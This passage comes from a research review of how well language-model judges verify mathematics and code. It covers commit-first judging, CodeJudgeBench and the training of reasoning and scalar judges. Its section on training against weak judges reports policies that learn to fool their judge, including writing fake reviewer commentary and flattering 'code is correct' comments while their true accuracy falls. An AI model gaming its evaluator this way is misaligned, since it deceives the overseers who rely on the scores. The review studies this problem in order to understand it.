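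On research mathematics, Sonnet's verdicts were no better than chance. With 87 right and 123 wrong answers, the standard error of an AUC near 0.5 is at least 0.04, so Sonnet may still have the slight ability that the formula predicts, but it can't be as good a judge here as the one on factual questions.

On the factual questions, correcting for difficulty by comparing answers within questions lowered Sonnet's AUC from 0.855, which was above the predicted limit, to 0.735. GPQA has only one answer per question, so this correction is impossible there, which may explain why Haiku exceeded its limit. Chen and colleagues also suggest that seeing a worked answer can help a weak judge solve a problem that it would fail alone. These explanations make the limit hard to refute. The better evidence for the model is that judging collapsed on the one task where solving was near the guessing rate.

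Haiku's result on the factual questions seems to reflect shared errors, since it was judging its own answers. Solving the formula for s gives 0.365, almost exactly its 36.7% error rate on those questions. We would expect this if Haiku repeated all its own mistakes when judging, but random noise in its scores could lower the AUC in the same way.

Four judges from other developers showed the same pattern. On the research mathematics they solved 8% to 21% of the questions, where guessing would solve 20%, and had AUCs between 0.31 and 0.57. On the factual questions they solved 33% to 80% and had AUCs between 0.67 and 0.80. DeepSeek-V4-flash gives the clearest comparison because it judged both kinds of question. It solved 73% of GPQA with an AUC of 0.76, but only 8% of the mathematics with an AUC of 0.31. The 8% is a lower bound on its ability, since three-quarters of its attempts ran out of tokens.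 These AUCs are not corrected for difficulty, but in the main experiment that correction hardly changed the mathematics result.

Published benchmark scores can overstate how many problems a judge can solve. Sonnet solved 84.0% of the GPQA questions it finished answering, but 62.6% of all the GPQA questions, because it tended to run out of tokens on the hard ones. It solved 54.7% of similar questions that it was less likely to have seen in training.

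In a small follow-up, Chen and colleagues let the judge decide which revised instructions to keep. On the mathematics, the judge's AUC was below chance, and it accepted half of the harmful revisions. The final instructions scored 0.238, compared with 0.350 when revisions were kept at random and 0.363 when an answer key decided. With two runs per method, the exact sizes of these differences mean little, but both runs with the judge scored lower than both runs with random choice. On the factual questions, a judge with a within-question AUC of 0.735 accepted no harmful revisions but rejected 44% of the helpful ones.

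### Committing to an answer first

The hidden-solver model assumes that the judge's solution doesn't depend on the answer it is judging, but real judges often break this assumption. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026), Qwen3-4B could solve 93% of the grade-school problems in GSM8K, so if it solved each one independently and accepted only matching answers, it should have accepted at most 7% of wrong answers. When prompted to recompute the answer, it accepted 71.9%. The wrong answers came from a copy of the model that had trained on its own verdicts, so they were unusually convincing.

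Zhou then required the judge to write its own answer before making any comparison, with the other answer still visible. This procedure, called commit-first judging, lowered the share of wrong answers the judge accepted to 1.2%. The judge already had the ability but had not used it, which is an extreme form of the solve-to-judge gap.

Commit-first judging in effect forces the judge to behave like the hidden solver, so it should fail on problems the judge can't solve. Zhou found signs of this in a test on programming problems, where each judge chose among 16 programs written by Qwen3-1.7B. Zhou measured how much the judge's pass rate for the chosen programs exceeded their true pass rate. Committing first cut this excess from 0.378 to 0.227 for an 8-billion-parameter judge, but raised it from 0.588 to 0.637 for a 1.7-billion-parameter judge, whose own programs were mostly wrong.

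Gozel examined the failure more closely in *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (September 2026). In each run, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote 96 programs for a small Python task in 12 rounds of eight, and each later round started from the two best programs of the round before. Half of a program's score came from visible tests and half from a judge, Claude Opus 4.8, running in a widely used evaluation tool. Hidden tests checked whether the program actually worked.

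One task was to merge intervals that overlap or touch. The intervals (1, 2) and (2, 3) should become (1, 3), while (1, 2) and (3, 4) should stay apart. The winning program merged both pairs, and no visible test could reveal the error. In one run 90 of the 96 programs scored at least 0.8 out of 1 while failing the hidden tests, and in another run 93 did. The judge gave the winning program full marks and cited the faulty line as a reason, wrongly claiming that the task requires merging (1, 2) with (3, 4).

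When Gozel asked the judge to solve this task itself, it succeeded in one of three attempts, and its wrong programs contained variants of the same mistake. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller and cheaper judge, solved the task all three times and misjudged only four of 96 programs. A model's ability to solve this task predicted the quality of its verdicts better than its general strength did.

With commit-first judging, no program fooled Opus on the interval task in either run. Only one run recorded the solution Opus committed to, and that solution was correct. This may have been partly luck, since Opus solved the task in one of three attempts. The judge solves the task only once per run, so if its solution had been wrong, it would have judged all 96 programs against that wrong solution.

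On another task, converting written durations into numbers, neither judge found a correct solution in three attempts. Committing first raised the number of programs that fooled Opus from 37 and 41 to 50 and 75. In one run, the final programs passed an average of 66.7% of the hidden tests, the same score as the judge's own faulty solution, while the evaluation score was 0.99. The other run recovered to 95.8%.

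Gozel presents this as a demonstration, not a survey. It covers four small tasks, two of which were so easy that nothing went wrong, with judges from one developer and at most two runs per condition. Gozel is also founding a company that assesses automated evaluators. But the test that explained the results is cheap to repeat elsewhere, since asking Opus to solve each task three times cost about 15 pence in total.

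Few developers seem to use the method. Gozel found 24 default judge prompts in popular evaluation tools that could sensibly use it. None of them has the judge commit to its own solution before seeing the answer, and nine have it work through the problem with the answer already in view.

### Training a policy on a weak judge's verdicts

Wrong verdicts do more damage in training, because the policy learns to produce the kinds of wrong answer that the judge accepts.

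The possible damage depends on the policy as well as the judge. Let A be the policy's true accuracy, f the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts, and m the share of right answers that it rejects. Zhou writes the judge's overestimate of the policy as

pass rate − A = (1 − A)f − Am

The judge's overestimate of a policy's accuracy can't exceed 1 − A, where A is the true accuracy, so it must be small for a policy that is usually right. Zhou made Qwen3-4B answer GSM8K problems without written reasoning, which held its accuracy near 20%, and trained it on its own verdicts. The share of answers it judged correct rose from 72% to 94% while accuracy stayed at about 20%, so the overestimate came close to its limit of 79 points.

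Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, show the same problem with larger models at Google DeepMind. Their policy was a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which solved 67% of the competition-style problems. Before they applied any remedy, the policy's accuracy rose to about 73% and then fell, while its reward kept rising. The judge's verdicts also became less closely related to the truth. When an answer key replaced the judge, the policy's accuracy reached 77%.

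By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of the policy's solutions contained commentary written as if it came from the judge or another reviewer. The judge's analyses shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. When Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting it to fifty words, the policy learned to exploit it faster. They also point out that the judge ruled only on the final answer, so even if it found a flaw in the reasoning, it might still have to work out the answer itself.

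In October 2026, Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, measured how fast this happens with different judges. Two small Qwen2.5 policies, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, trained by GRPO on GSM8K problems. Each run used one judge that never changed and never saw the answer key. For each pairing, Wang set the score needed for acceptance so that the judge accepted 80% of the policy's right answers at the start. If f₀ is the share of wrong answers it accepted at that point and f the share later on, the fooled fraction is

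h = (f − f₀)/(1 − f₀)

It is 0 at the start and reaches 1 when the judge accepts every wrong answer. The table shows the results for the smaller policy, which solved 33% of the test problems before this training.

| Judge | AUC at the start | Wrong answers accepted at the start | Accepted in steps 101–150 | Training step at which h reaches 0.3 | Policy's accuracy after 150 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
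| OLMo-2 1B | 0.759 | 43% | 99% | 13 | 2% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.740 | 45% | 99% | 14 | 9% |
| Llama-3.2 3B | 0.762 | 45% | 91% | 19 | 11% |
| OLMo-2 7B | 0.829 | 27% | 89% | 17 | 21% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.844 | 27% | 86% | 17 | 25% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 0.842 | 28% | 76% | 23 | 30% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.885 | 16% | 47% | 49 | 33% |

Against the weakest judges, the policy needed only 13 or 14 steps, each with 64 sampled answers, and lost most of its ability to solve the problems. Against the best judge, it needed about 49 steps and kept its accuracy, but even this judge ended up accepting nearly half of the wrong answers. Across the 12 combinations of policy and judge, those with a higher starting AUC tended to have a lower final fooled fraction (rank correlation −0.69, 95% interval −0.94 to −0.14).

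None of the judges clearly improved the policies' accuracy. In a control experiment with the answer key as the reward, the larger policy gained 5.4 percentage points. The smaller one gained 2.2, which could be chance, so its failure to improve under the best judge may not be due to the verdicts. The same doubt does not apply to the collapse to 2% under the weakest judge, because the policy trained with the answer key still solved about 32% of the same test problems after 150 steps.

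The answers that fooled the judges were ordinary wrong solutions. In one problem, Randy draws 5 pictures, Peter 8 and Quincy 28. The solution is correct until the last step, where it adds 5, 8 and 28 and gets 31 instead of 41. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge scored it 0.82 out of 1.

Wang also asked whether the speed depends on the judge itself or on how far it is ahead of the policy. With the 0.5B policy and the 3B Qwen judge, h reached 0.5 after about 26 steps, compared with 90 for the 1.5B policy and the 7B judge, even though the first pair had a larger gap in ability, which should have protected it for longer. This suggests that the judge matters more than the gap, but Wang notes that 12 combinations are too few to separate the two explanations statistically. In the only combination where the judge was smaller than the policy, the two solved about the same number of problems, so the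 study hardly tests policies that are better than their judges.

Wang recorded solving ability for only two judges, Qwen2.5 1.5B and Qwen3 0.6B, which solved 60.5% and 58.5% of the test problems. Under the hidden-solver formula, they could reach AUCs of about 0.80 and 0.79 on free-text answers. Their measured AUCs were between 0.68 and 0.74, and both ended up accepting 98% to 99% of wrong answers. One likely reason is that every judge in the study had to answer "Yes" or "No" without first writing any reasoning. The speeds in the table therefore may not apply to reasoning reward models, although the policy in Kenton and colleagues' experiment still learned to exploit a judge that wrote an analysis.

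## Why is code harder to judge than mathematics?

A judge that works out 47 on the counting problem can reject every solution that ends in another number. A program has no final answer to compare, only its behaviour on every input it might receive. Take a function that should return the largest number in a list:

```
def largest(numbers):
    best = 0
    for n in numbers:
        if n > best:
            best = n
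    return best
```

Suppose a program meant to return the largest number in a list sets `best = 0`, then loops through the list and updates `best` whenever it finds a greater number. It correctly returns 9 for [4, 9, 2], but for [-3, -1] it returns 0 instead of -1, because neither number is greater than 0. Changing `best = 0` to `best = numbers[0]` fixes the bug, as does replacing the loop with code that sorts the list and returns its last element. The first fix looks almost the same as the wrong program, and the second looks nothing like either. If a judge writes its own solution and compares its text with these three programs, it therefore gets little evidence about which one to reject.

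To catch the bug, the judge has to try a list with only negative numbers. Suppose it traces the program on random lists of five numbers, each equally likely to be positive or negative. Only one in 32 such lists is entirely negative, so ten lists all miss the bug with probability (31/32)¹⁰, or about 73%. Tracing more lists that pass would still not prove the program correct, though a single failure would prove it wrong.

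Models often fail to think of the inputs that break their own programs. In *Coding Triangle*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025) had models solve 200 contest problems and write test cases for them. The programs passed the models' own tests more often than the official ones, by up to 5% when an official solution supplied the expected outputs and by up to 40% when the model wrote those as well. The larger figure probably includes cases where the program and the expected output contain the same misunderstanding. Showing the model a correct human-written program improved its tests, but showing it a correct explanation of the method did not, so understanding how to solve a problem is apparently not enough to find its edge cases.

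### The same selector on both subjects

Most comparisons between mathematics and code use different tests for each, which may differ in difficulty. Toshniwal, Ficek and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N*, come closer to a fair comparison. Their selector reads eight attempts at a problem and picks one. Picking at random would match the accuracy of a single attempt on average, and no selector can exceed the share of problems with at least one correct attempt, so a useful measure is

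share of possible gain = (accuracy after selection − accuracy of one attempt) / (share with a correct attempt − accuracy of one attempt)

The table applies this formula to the paper's results for Qwen3-8B as a prompted selector. HMMT is a mathematics competition, like AIME, and the programming problems come from LiveCodeBench.

| Attempts by | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
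| Qwen3-1.7B | 83% | 79% | 49% | 64% |
| Qwen3-4B | 74% | 50% | 66% | 29% |
| Qwen3-8B | 73% | 52% | 95% | 22% |

Code is no harder to judge than mathematics when the attempts come from the weakest model, but it is harder when they come from stronger models, including the selector itself. The mathematics figures are imprecise because each competition has few problems, but all six mathematics figures for the stronger models are well above those for code.

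Selecting a correct solution is easier in mathematics partly because correct solutions end in the same answer, so a selector can choose the most common answer without judging the solutions. For Qwen3-8B's attempts, this majority vote achieves 43% to 59% of the possible gain. Correct programs rarely have the same text, so a selector can't count them this way without running them.

Toshniwal and colleagues also trained a 1.7-billion-parameter selector by reinforcement learning. When it chose among Qwen3-1.7B's attempts, training on mathematics raised accuracy on AIME 2024 from 48.8% to 65.0%. Training on code raised accuracy on LiveCodeBench only from 34.7% to 36.8%, and training on mathematics raised it almost as much, to 36.5%. They suggest that the gains on code were smaller because program tests give noisier labels than mathematical answer keys, and because comparing programs requires attention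 to edge cases, running time and implementation details all at once.

### CodeJudgeBench

JudgeBench has only 42 coding pairs from GPT-4o. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *CodeJudgeBench*, collected 5,352 from stronger models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on recent programming-contest problems. There are three tasks:

- **Generation:** the judge picks the correct one of two programs.
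- **Repair:** it also sees a faulty program with its error message, and picks the attempted fix that works.
- **Test writing:** it sees two test cases, each an input with an expected output, and picks the one whose output is right.

Each judge evaluates every pair in both orders, and its score is the average over the two, so random guessing would score 50%. The table shows nine of the 26 judges.

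| Judge | Long reasoning | Generation | Repair | Test writing | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Yes | 82.0% | 84.9% | 79.5% | 82.1% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | Yes | 79.2% | 83.3% | 77.3% | 79.9% |
| QwQ-32B | Yes | 76.9% | 78.2% | 74.1% | 76.4% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Yes | 67.1% | 69.6% | 66.4% | 67.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | Yes | 71.2% | 71.5% | 54.1% | 65.6% |
| RM-R1-32B | Yes | 65.8% | 63.9% | 58.2% | 62.6% |
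| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | No | 58.3% | 65.9% | 53.2% | 59.1% |
| Self-Taught-70B | No | 57.4% | 59.9% | 51.7% | 56.4% |
| AceCodeRM-32B (scalar) | No | 57.8% | 51.5% | 56.6% | 55.3% |

All 17 judges with long reasoning averaged above 62%, and the other nine all averaged below 60%. Most of those nine also wrote some analysis, so the contrast is mainly between long and short reasoning. The judges in the two groups also differ in age and training data, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning. Qwen3-8B beat Self-Taught-70B, a much larger model trained specifically to judge, by 9 points. But on test writing, where the judge has to work out the outputs itself, Qwen3-8B was only slightly better than chance.

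RM-R1-32B, made by training the reasoning model R1-Distill-Qwen-32B to judge, scored 5 points lower here than the original model. Jiang and colleagues suspect that the data used to train it to judge contained too little code.

Accuracy again depended on which model wrote the programs. Twelve judges that saw only the code averaged 79% accuracy on programs by Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 62% on programs by Gemini 2.5 Pro. As a judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 90% on Claude's programs and 73% on its own.

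### Order, names and comments

A judge that worked out what a program does would give the same verdict after any change that didn't affect the program's behaviour. Jiang and colleagues found that moving the correct answer from one position to the other changed accuracy by up to 14%. RM-R1-32B and Claude 3.7 Sonnet favoured whichever answer came second, while Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most stable. In the conference version, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) add that variable names and misleading comments also affected all the judges.

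*Don't Judge Code by Its Cover* (Moon, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) studied such changes in five programming languages. The table uses its figures for GPT-4o on Python programs. The last column is the average of the other two.

| Change to the program | Correct programs judged correctly | Wrong programs judged correctly | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.7% | 63.1% | 73.9% |
| A comment declares the code correct | 92.2% | 51.0% | 71.6% |
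| Different variable names | 87.3% | 55.4% | 71.4% |
| A misleading description of the task | 60.5% | 82.5% | 71.5% |

The misleading description made GPT-4o reject 24 more correct programs in every hundred, but also catch 19 more wrong ones. Most of the effect is therefore on how readily the judge approves programs, rather than on how well it distinguishes correct programs from wrong ones. Across the six changes and five languages in *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, the average of the two rates (correct programs accepted and wrong programs rejected) never fell by more than 6 points. A shift in approval still matters when only one of two competing programs has the flattering comment, or when a policy learns to write such comments to earn reward. Asking the judges to write test cases before scoring did not remove the problem.

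*CodeCrash* tests how well models predict a program's output, a skill that judges need. Misleading text and other changes to the code lowered the performance of 17 models by 23.2% on average. When the models wrote out their reasoning, the loss was still 13.8%.

### What reinforcement learning contributes

Venkatkrishna, Paul and Gurevych (2026), in *Aletheia*, examined which parts of the training make a reasoning judge good at code. Their judges read two to five programs, exactly one of which passes every test, and pick that one. Guessing scores about 32%. The full method is GRPO with a reward of 1 for the right choice and 0 otherwise, and the judge may write up to 16,384 tokens of reasoning during training. The researchers then changed one part at a time:

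- "Short reasoning" replaces the long analysis with an ordinary explanation.
- "Prepared judgments" trains on judgments collected in advance, where the full method uses fresh ones from the improving judge.
- "Right choices only" learns from successful judgments and ignores the failures.

| Training | 1.5B | 7B | 14B | 14B, harder programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 49.6% | 74.8% | 88.0% | 66.8% |
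| Short reasoning | 38.8% | 57.7% | 63.5% | 44.2% |
| Prepared judgments | 21.7% | 63.8% | 82.6% | 67.6% |
| Right choices only | 34.8% | 60.9% | 75.6% | 65.2% |

For the smallest judge, fresh judgments mattered most. It almost never chose correctly before training, so it could learn little from judgments prepared in advance. For the 14B judge, long reasoning mattered most, but that comparison also changed the token limit. When both versions had 4,096 tokens, long reasoning scored 73.2% and short reasoning 63.5%. Raising the limit to 16,384 added 15 points, but each training step took more than four times as much compute. For the 7B judge, the advantage of long reasoning at equal limits was only 2 points.

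The last column supports the edge-case explanation. Wrong programs pass at most half of the tests in the ordinary lists but 70% to 90% in the harder ones, so fewer inputs expose the bug. The best 14B judge's accuracy is 21 points lower on the harder lists. The judges had trained only on the easier kind, which may explain some of the drop.

Long reasoning also protected the judge against superficial changes. When the researchers made wrong programs look better and correct ones look worse, the fully trained 14B judge still scored 83.7%, while the short-reasoning version fell to 54.2%.

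### The case for scalar models

In *Themis*, Paul, Gurevych and Glavaš (2026) make the strongest case for judging code without written reasoning. They trained scalar reward models of 0.6 to 32 billion parameters on more than 350,000 pairs of programs in eight languages. The pairs cover correctness, speed, memory use, readability and security. They used the Bradley-Terry loss with two additions, one that preserves the model's ability to write the better program and one that discourages extreme scores.

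On its developers' own benchmark of about 8,900 pairs, the 32B model preferred the correct program in 94.3% of the pairs that test correctness. A generative model of the same size from NVIDIA scored 79.3%, and R3-Qwen3-14B, a reasoning model, scored 56.8%. Even the 0.6B scalar model reached 77.0%. Over all five criteria, the 32B model's accuracy ranged from 89.7% in C++ to 95.2% in Java. Variety in the training data matters for accuracy across languages. An 8B version trained on 50,000 Python pairs scored 86.0% on Python but only 69.8% on C++, while one trained on 50,000 pairs from all the languages scored 83.6% on C++.

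The comparison with reasoning models is not quite fair, however, because those models had to score one program at a time and wrote their scores as text, which allows few distinct values. One generative model scored 6.9% on memory use, where guessing would give 50%, so ties almost certainly counted as errors. In *CodeJudgeBench*, when QwQ-32B rated each program separately on a scale of 1 to 5, it ranked 46% of the pairs correctly and 7% wrongly, and tied on the other 47%. Counting each tie as half correct would give it 69%, closer to the 77% it scored when it compared the programs directly.

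The scalar models also had an advantage because about half of the correctness pairs come from RunBugRun, a collection of buggy and corrected contest programs that also supplied some of their training data. On pairs of contest programs with the misleading changes from *Aletheia*, the 32B scalar model scored 81% to 83%, where chance is 50%. The 14B reasoning judge scored 83.7% on a harder task, choosing from lists of up to five programs. If comparisons were independent, 82% on pairs would correspond to about 62% on those lists, though the scalar model's actual score would probably be somewhat higher.

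Generative judges can also improve on code. *RM-OPD* (2026) reports 79.2% on the Themis code test for its best judge, compared with 68.2% for a 7B version of RM-R1. It may have presented the pairs differently from Paul and colleagues, so the two sets of scores are not directly comparable.

A score that takes little compute can also reflect how easy a problem is rather than whether a program is correct. Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026), in *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, asked two models for one-word verdicts on programs and tried to predict correctness from signals such as the models' confidence and internal states. The predictors carried over from one benchmark to another, but mainly because they detected problems on which the model tends to fail. They were much less useful for ranking programs written for the same problem, which is necessary for selecting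 the best one.

### Judges that approve almost everything

*Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 language models as judges of feedback on 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students. Other language models wrote the feedback, such as an explanation of a bug or a suggested fix. Most of the judges accepted more than 96% of the valid comments but rejected fewer than 25% of the invalid ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected the most invalid comments, 53.5%, but accepted only 83.8% of the valid ones.

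Ordinary accuracy hides this weakness because only about 7.5% of the comments were invalid. If g is the true share of valid comments, t the share of valid comments that a judge accepts and n the share of invalid ones that it rejects, then

share judged valid = g × t + (1 − g) × (1 − n)

When 92.5% of comments are valid (g), a judge that accepts 96% of valid comments (t) and rejects only 25% of invalid ones (n) marks 94.4% of all comments as valid. This looks accurate because it is close to the true share. If only half of the comments were valid, the same judge would still mark 85.5% as valid.

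A majority vote of all 14 judges caught only 19.2% of the invalid comments. Rejecting a comment whenever four judges objected raised this to 30.9%, while still accepting 95.5% of the valid ones. Jain and colleagues also used human labels for five models to estimate each judge's error rates and correct for them with the formula. The correction brought the estimated share of valid comments within 1.2 percentage points of the true share, but it can't identify which comments are invalid.

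Judges of code are sometimes too strict. *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025) found that every judge it tested rated correct human-written code too low. In a few other apparent errors, the judge had rightly rejected a faulty program that passed its tests. *VerifierBench* (2026) found similar strictness in checking programs written by models. On code tasks, the checkers written by 19 models, including GPT-6 Astra, accepted an average of only 40.2% of valid solutions. A checker written for one form of solution will reject correct alternatives, much as a judge might reject the sorting version of the largest-number function for not using a loop.

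### Does the difference persist in newer models?

In 2024, Tan and colleagues tested four models at both solving and judging JudgeBench's questions. All four were worse at judging than solving in coding, but better at judging in mathematics. OpenAI's o3-mini, at high effort, later judged all 42 coding pairs correctly but only 49 of the 56 mathematics pairs. But a judge with a true error rate of up to about 7% could still get all 42 right, and the programs in those pairs came from GPT-4o, whose mistakes are easier to spot than those of later models. Gemini 2.5 Pro was also nearly perfect on JudgeBench's code when Jiang and colleagues tested it, but it averaged 82% on their own pairs.

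How well newer judges do on code also depends on which model wrote the programs. In He and colleagues' JudgeBench results, Qwen3.5-35B did about as well on code as on mathematics when GPT-4o had written the answers, but 14 points worse on code when Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written them, though with few coding pairs. The gap between code and mathematics has therefore disappeared for programs by older, weaker models, but probably persists for programs by stronger ones. *CodeJudgeBench* doesn't show how large the gap is now, because its judges date from 2025 or earlier.

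Whether code is harder to judge also depends on the kind of mathematics. Most mathematics benchmarks for judges use problems with a single final answer. A proof is more like a program, since two valid proofs can look completely different and one unjustified step can invalidate the whole argument. In *AdvancedMathBench*, even GPT-5.5 accepted about a quarter of the invalid proofs.

Detecting some errors in code also requires facts that reasoning can't supply. *Delulu* (2026) asked GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.2-Codex and GLM-4.7 to judge real code completions and versions of them with invented elements, such as a nonexistent software package. The judges reasoned before answering and had to judge both versions correctly, so random guessing would score 25%. On invented packages, every judge scored below 56%, and GLM-4.7 scored 17%. Nobody had yet run the code to confirm that these packages were invented,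 so some may have been real.

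## What helps when the judge cannot solve the problem?

Under the hidden-solver model, a judge that never finds the right answer can do no better than guess. But checking an answer can be easier than solving the problem. For example, you can confirm that x = 7 solves x³ + x = 350 by computing 343 + 7 = 350, without knowing how to solve the equation. Chen and colleagues accept this and leave such problems out of their model. How well a judge can do without solving the problem therefore depends on how many problems allow this kind of check, and on what else can help with the rest.

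### When checking is easier than solving

Substitution works when the question states a condition that the answer must meet. If a problem asks for every solution, substitution can show that the listed solutions are correct, but not that the list is complete. Other questions, such as the counting problem, have nothing to substitute into, so checking 47 means counting again.

A small case can still expose a wrong method when the judge cannot solve the full problem. The solution ending in 53 adds the number of multiples of 3 to the number of multiples of 5. For the integers from 1 to 15, that method gives 5 + 3 = 8, but only seven numbers qualify (3, 5, 6, 9, 10, 12 and 15). The judge can therefore reject the solution without finding the correct answer, 47. Getting a small case right is much weaker evidence that a method is correct. The largest-number function, for example, fails only on lists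 of negative numbers, so it gives the right result on any other small list.

A judge given a written proof can check whether each step follows from the ones before, instead of finding a proof itself. *LemmaBench* (2026), which tests models on lemmas from new research papers, suggests this is why human mathematicians found its model judge reliable. But if a proof justifies its hardest step only with the word "clearly", checking that step may take as much work as proving it.

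*When Does Verification Pay Off?* compares nine sets of problems. Relative to how often models solved the problems, their verdicts were most accurate on Sudoku, logic puzzles, school mathematics and the AIME competition. They were less accurate on general knowledge and science questions, where a judge needs much the same facts as a solver. Matrix multiplication was also in the less accurate group. Mathematicians have known a shortcut for checking a product since the 1970s, although the paper says there is none. A judge that uses it multiplies both sides of the claimed equation by a random vector and compares the results, which takes far less arithmetic than multiplying the matrices again.

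### A known answer

A judge that has the correct answer only needs to compare the response with it. Yan, Jiang and colleagues (2025) measured how much this helps in *VerifyBench*. They collected 1,000 questions in mathematics, logic and general reasoning, each with one right and one wrong response. At least two people labelled every response. The judge sees one response at a time, so guessing scores 50%.

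| Judge | With the correct answer | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 95.8% | 78.9% |
| Qwen3-4B | 92.0% | 74.4% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 81.1% | 62.1% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 83.3% | 75.0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 44.2% | 44.5% |

The best judge without the answer, a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters, scored 80.2%, slightly less than the 1.7-billion-parameter model scored when given the answer. Expert references in *No Free Labels* and the true answers supplied in the S2J tests had similar effects. The smallest Llama model did not improve, so a judge needs some ability even to compare answers.

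Judging is hard partly because two correct answers can look different. Judges often rejected an expression because it was not simplified, or a list of values because it was in a different order. GPT-4o correctly judged 94.8% of numerical answers but only 78.1% of equations. Math-verify, a widely used rule-based program, scored 83.6% on numbers and 8.6% on answers in words. Rejecting every answer would score 50%, so answers the program could not read probably counted as errors.

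Yan and colleagues built a harder test, VerifyBench-Hard, from 1,000 responses on which five good judges had split three to two. GPT-4o scored best, at 72.6%, barely better than the 70.9% it would have scored by rejecting everything, since 709 of the responses are wrong. The selection partly explains the low scores, because at least two of the five judges had to be wrong about each response. But GPT-4o was not one of the five, so the responses are hard for other judges too.

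An answer key can make training and testing more reliable, but it can't help a judge with an open problem.

### Running code

Code can do calculations that a language model gets wrong. *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the task was to write a letter entirely in capitals that uses the letter O at least 40 times. Qwen3-8B, judging without code, counted 23 in the first response and 20 in the second, and picked the second. The paper's judge, TIR-Judge, wrote a short program that counted 58 and 60. The program also showed that the second response was not all in capitals, so TIR-Judge picked the first.

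TIR-Judge alternates between reasoning and running code. At step k, it writes some reasoning r and a program c, an interpreter I runs the program, and the output o joins the text that the judge reads next:

oₖ = I(cₖ), sₖ = sₖ₋₁ followed by rₖ, cₖ and oₖ

TIR-Judge can run code in an interpreter as it reasons towards a verdict. Xu and colleagues trained it on about 26,000 preference examples with a variant of GRPO. A correct verdict earns a reward of 1 if the format is correct and the judge made at most three interpreter calls, all without errors. It earns 0.1 if either condition fails, and a wrong verdict earns 0. On safety and general helpfulness questions, the judge gets the full reward only if it runs no code, which teaches it when code is unnecessary. One version first learned to imitate Gemini 2.5 Flash, while another, TIR-Judge-Zero, learned only from its own successful judgments.

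The table shows accuracy when the judges compare pairs.

| Judge | MATH | MBPP-Plus (code) | CodeJudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, text only | 80.2% | 57.8% | 60.8% |
| Qwen3-8B, can run code | 85.2% | 54.3% | 54.9% |
| TIR-Judge-Zero, 8B | 94.0% | 68.8% | 69.3% |
| RM-R1, 7B, text only | 91.2% | 60.5% | 63.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, text only | 85.5% | 86.5% | 66.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, can run code | 87.5% | 85.2% | 66.3% |

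Without extra training, being able to run code made Qwen3-8B better at judging mathematics but worse at judging code. TIR-Judge-Zero, which was trained with code execution, beat the original model by 8.5 to 13.8 points, but this gain combines the effects of the tool and the training. Xu and colleagues therefore trained another version on the same data with code execution switched off. The version with code was more accurate on reasoning and on following instructions, and slightly less accurate on chat and safety, though the paper shows these margins only in a chart. Qwen3's long reasoning mode was off throughout, so the experiment doesn't show how much code would add to a judge that already reasons at length. RM-R1, which reasons at length but doesn't run code, came within 3 points of TIR-Judge-Zero on MATH.

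Being able to run code did not make Gemini any better at judging it. Running a program shows only what it does on a chosen input, so the judge still has to find an input that exposes the bug.

In mathematics, running code often helps the judge solve more problems. On the counting problem, a one-line program can test every integer from 1 to 100 and print 47, even if the judge would have missed the overlap. The judge still can't solve every problem, since a research problem, for example, may have no finite list of cases to test.

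### A judge that makes different mistakes

If the judge and the policy misread a question in the same way, the judge's program will confirm the policy's mistake. A judge from another model family may be less likely to share it. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* measures the benefit with the quantity described earlier, the accuracy of accepted answers minus the accuracy of all answers, and calls it verifier gain. If A is the policy's accuracy, t the share of right answers that the judge accepts and f the share of wrong ones, then

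gain = At / (At + (1 − A)f) − A

The formula predicts the improvement from sampling answers until the judge accepts one, with no limit on attempts. The researchers compared its predictions with real sampling for all 144 pairings of 12 models. The predictions became more accurate as the researchers raised the limit in real sampling from three attempts to ten.

The formula shows why a judge helps less when it shares the policy's mistakes. Suppose a policy is right half the time and two judges each accept 80% of its right answers. If the first judge also accepts 60% of the wrong answers, keeping only the answers it accepts raises accuracy from 50% to 57%. If the second accepts only 30% of the wrong answers, accuracy rises to 73%.

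On average, models gained least from checking their own answers, somewhat more from a judge in the same family, and most from a judge in another family. To find out why, the researchers measured how similar two models' solutions were in wording and content. The more similar they were, the more wrong answers the judge accepted. Reasoning training raised the Qwen3 models' solving accuracy by 35.4 percentage points, but also made them more likely to accept their own wrong answers.

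These comparisons probably exaggerate the benefit of changing families. The gain can't exceed 1 − A, which is small when a strong model checks itself and large for the weak solvers in the other families. Weak solvers' mistakes are also easier to spot. A fairer test would have each judge assess equally accurate policies from its own family and from others.

Using a judge that differs from the policy also doesn't make up for the judge's inability to solve the problem. Under the hidden-solver model, a judge that solves none of the problems performs at chance, even if it shares none of the policy's errors.

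### Testing a solution on a related problem

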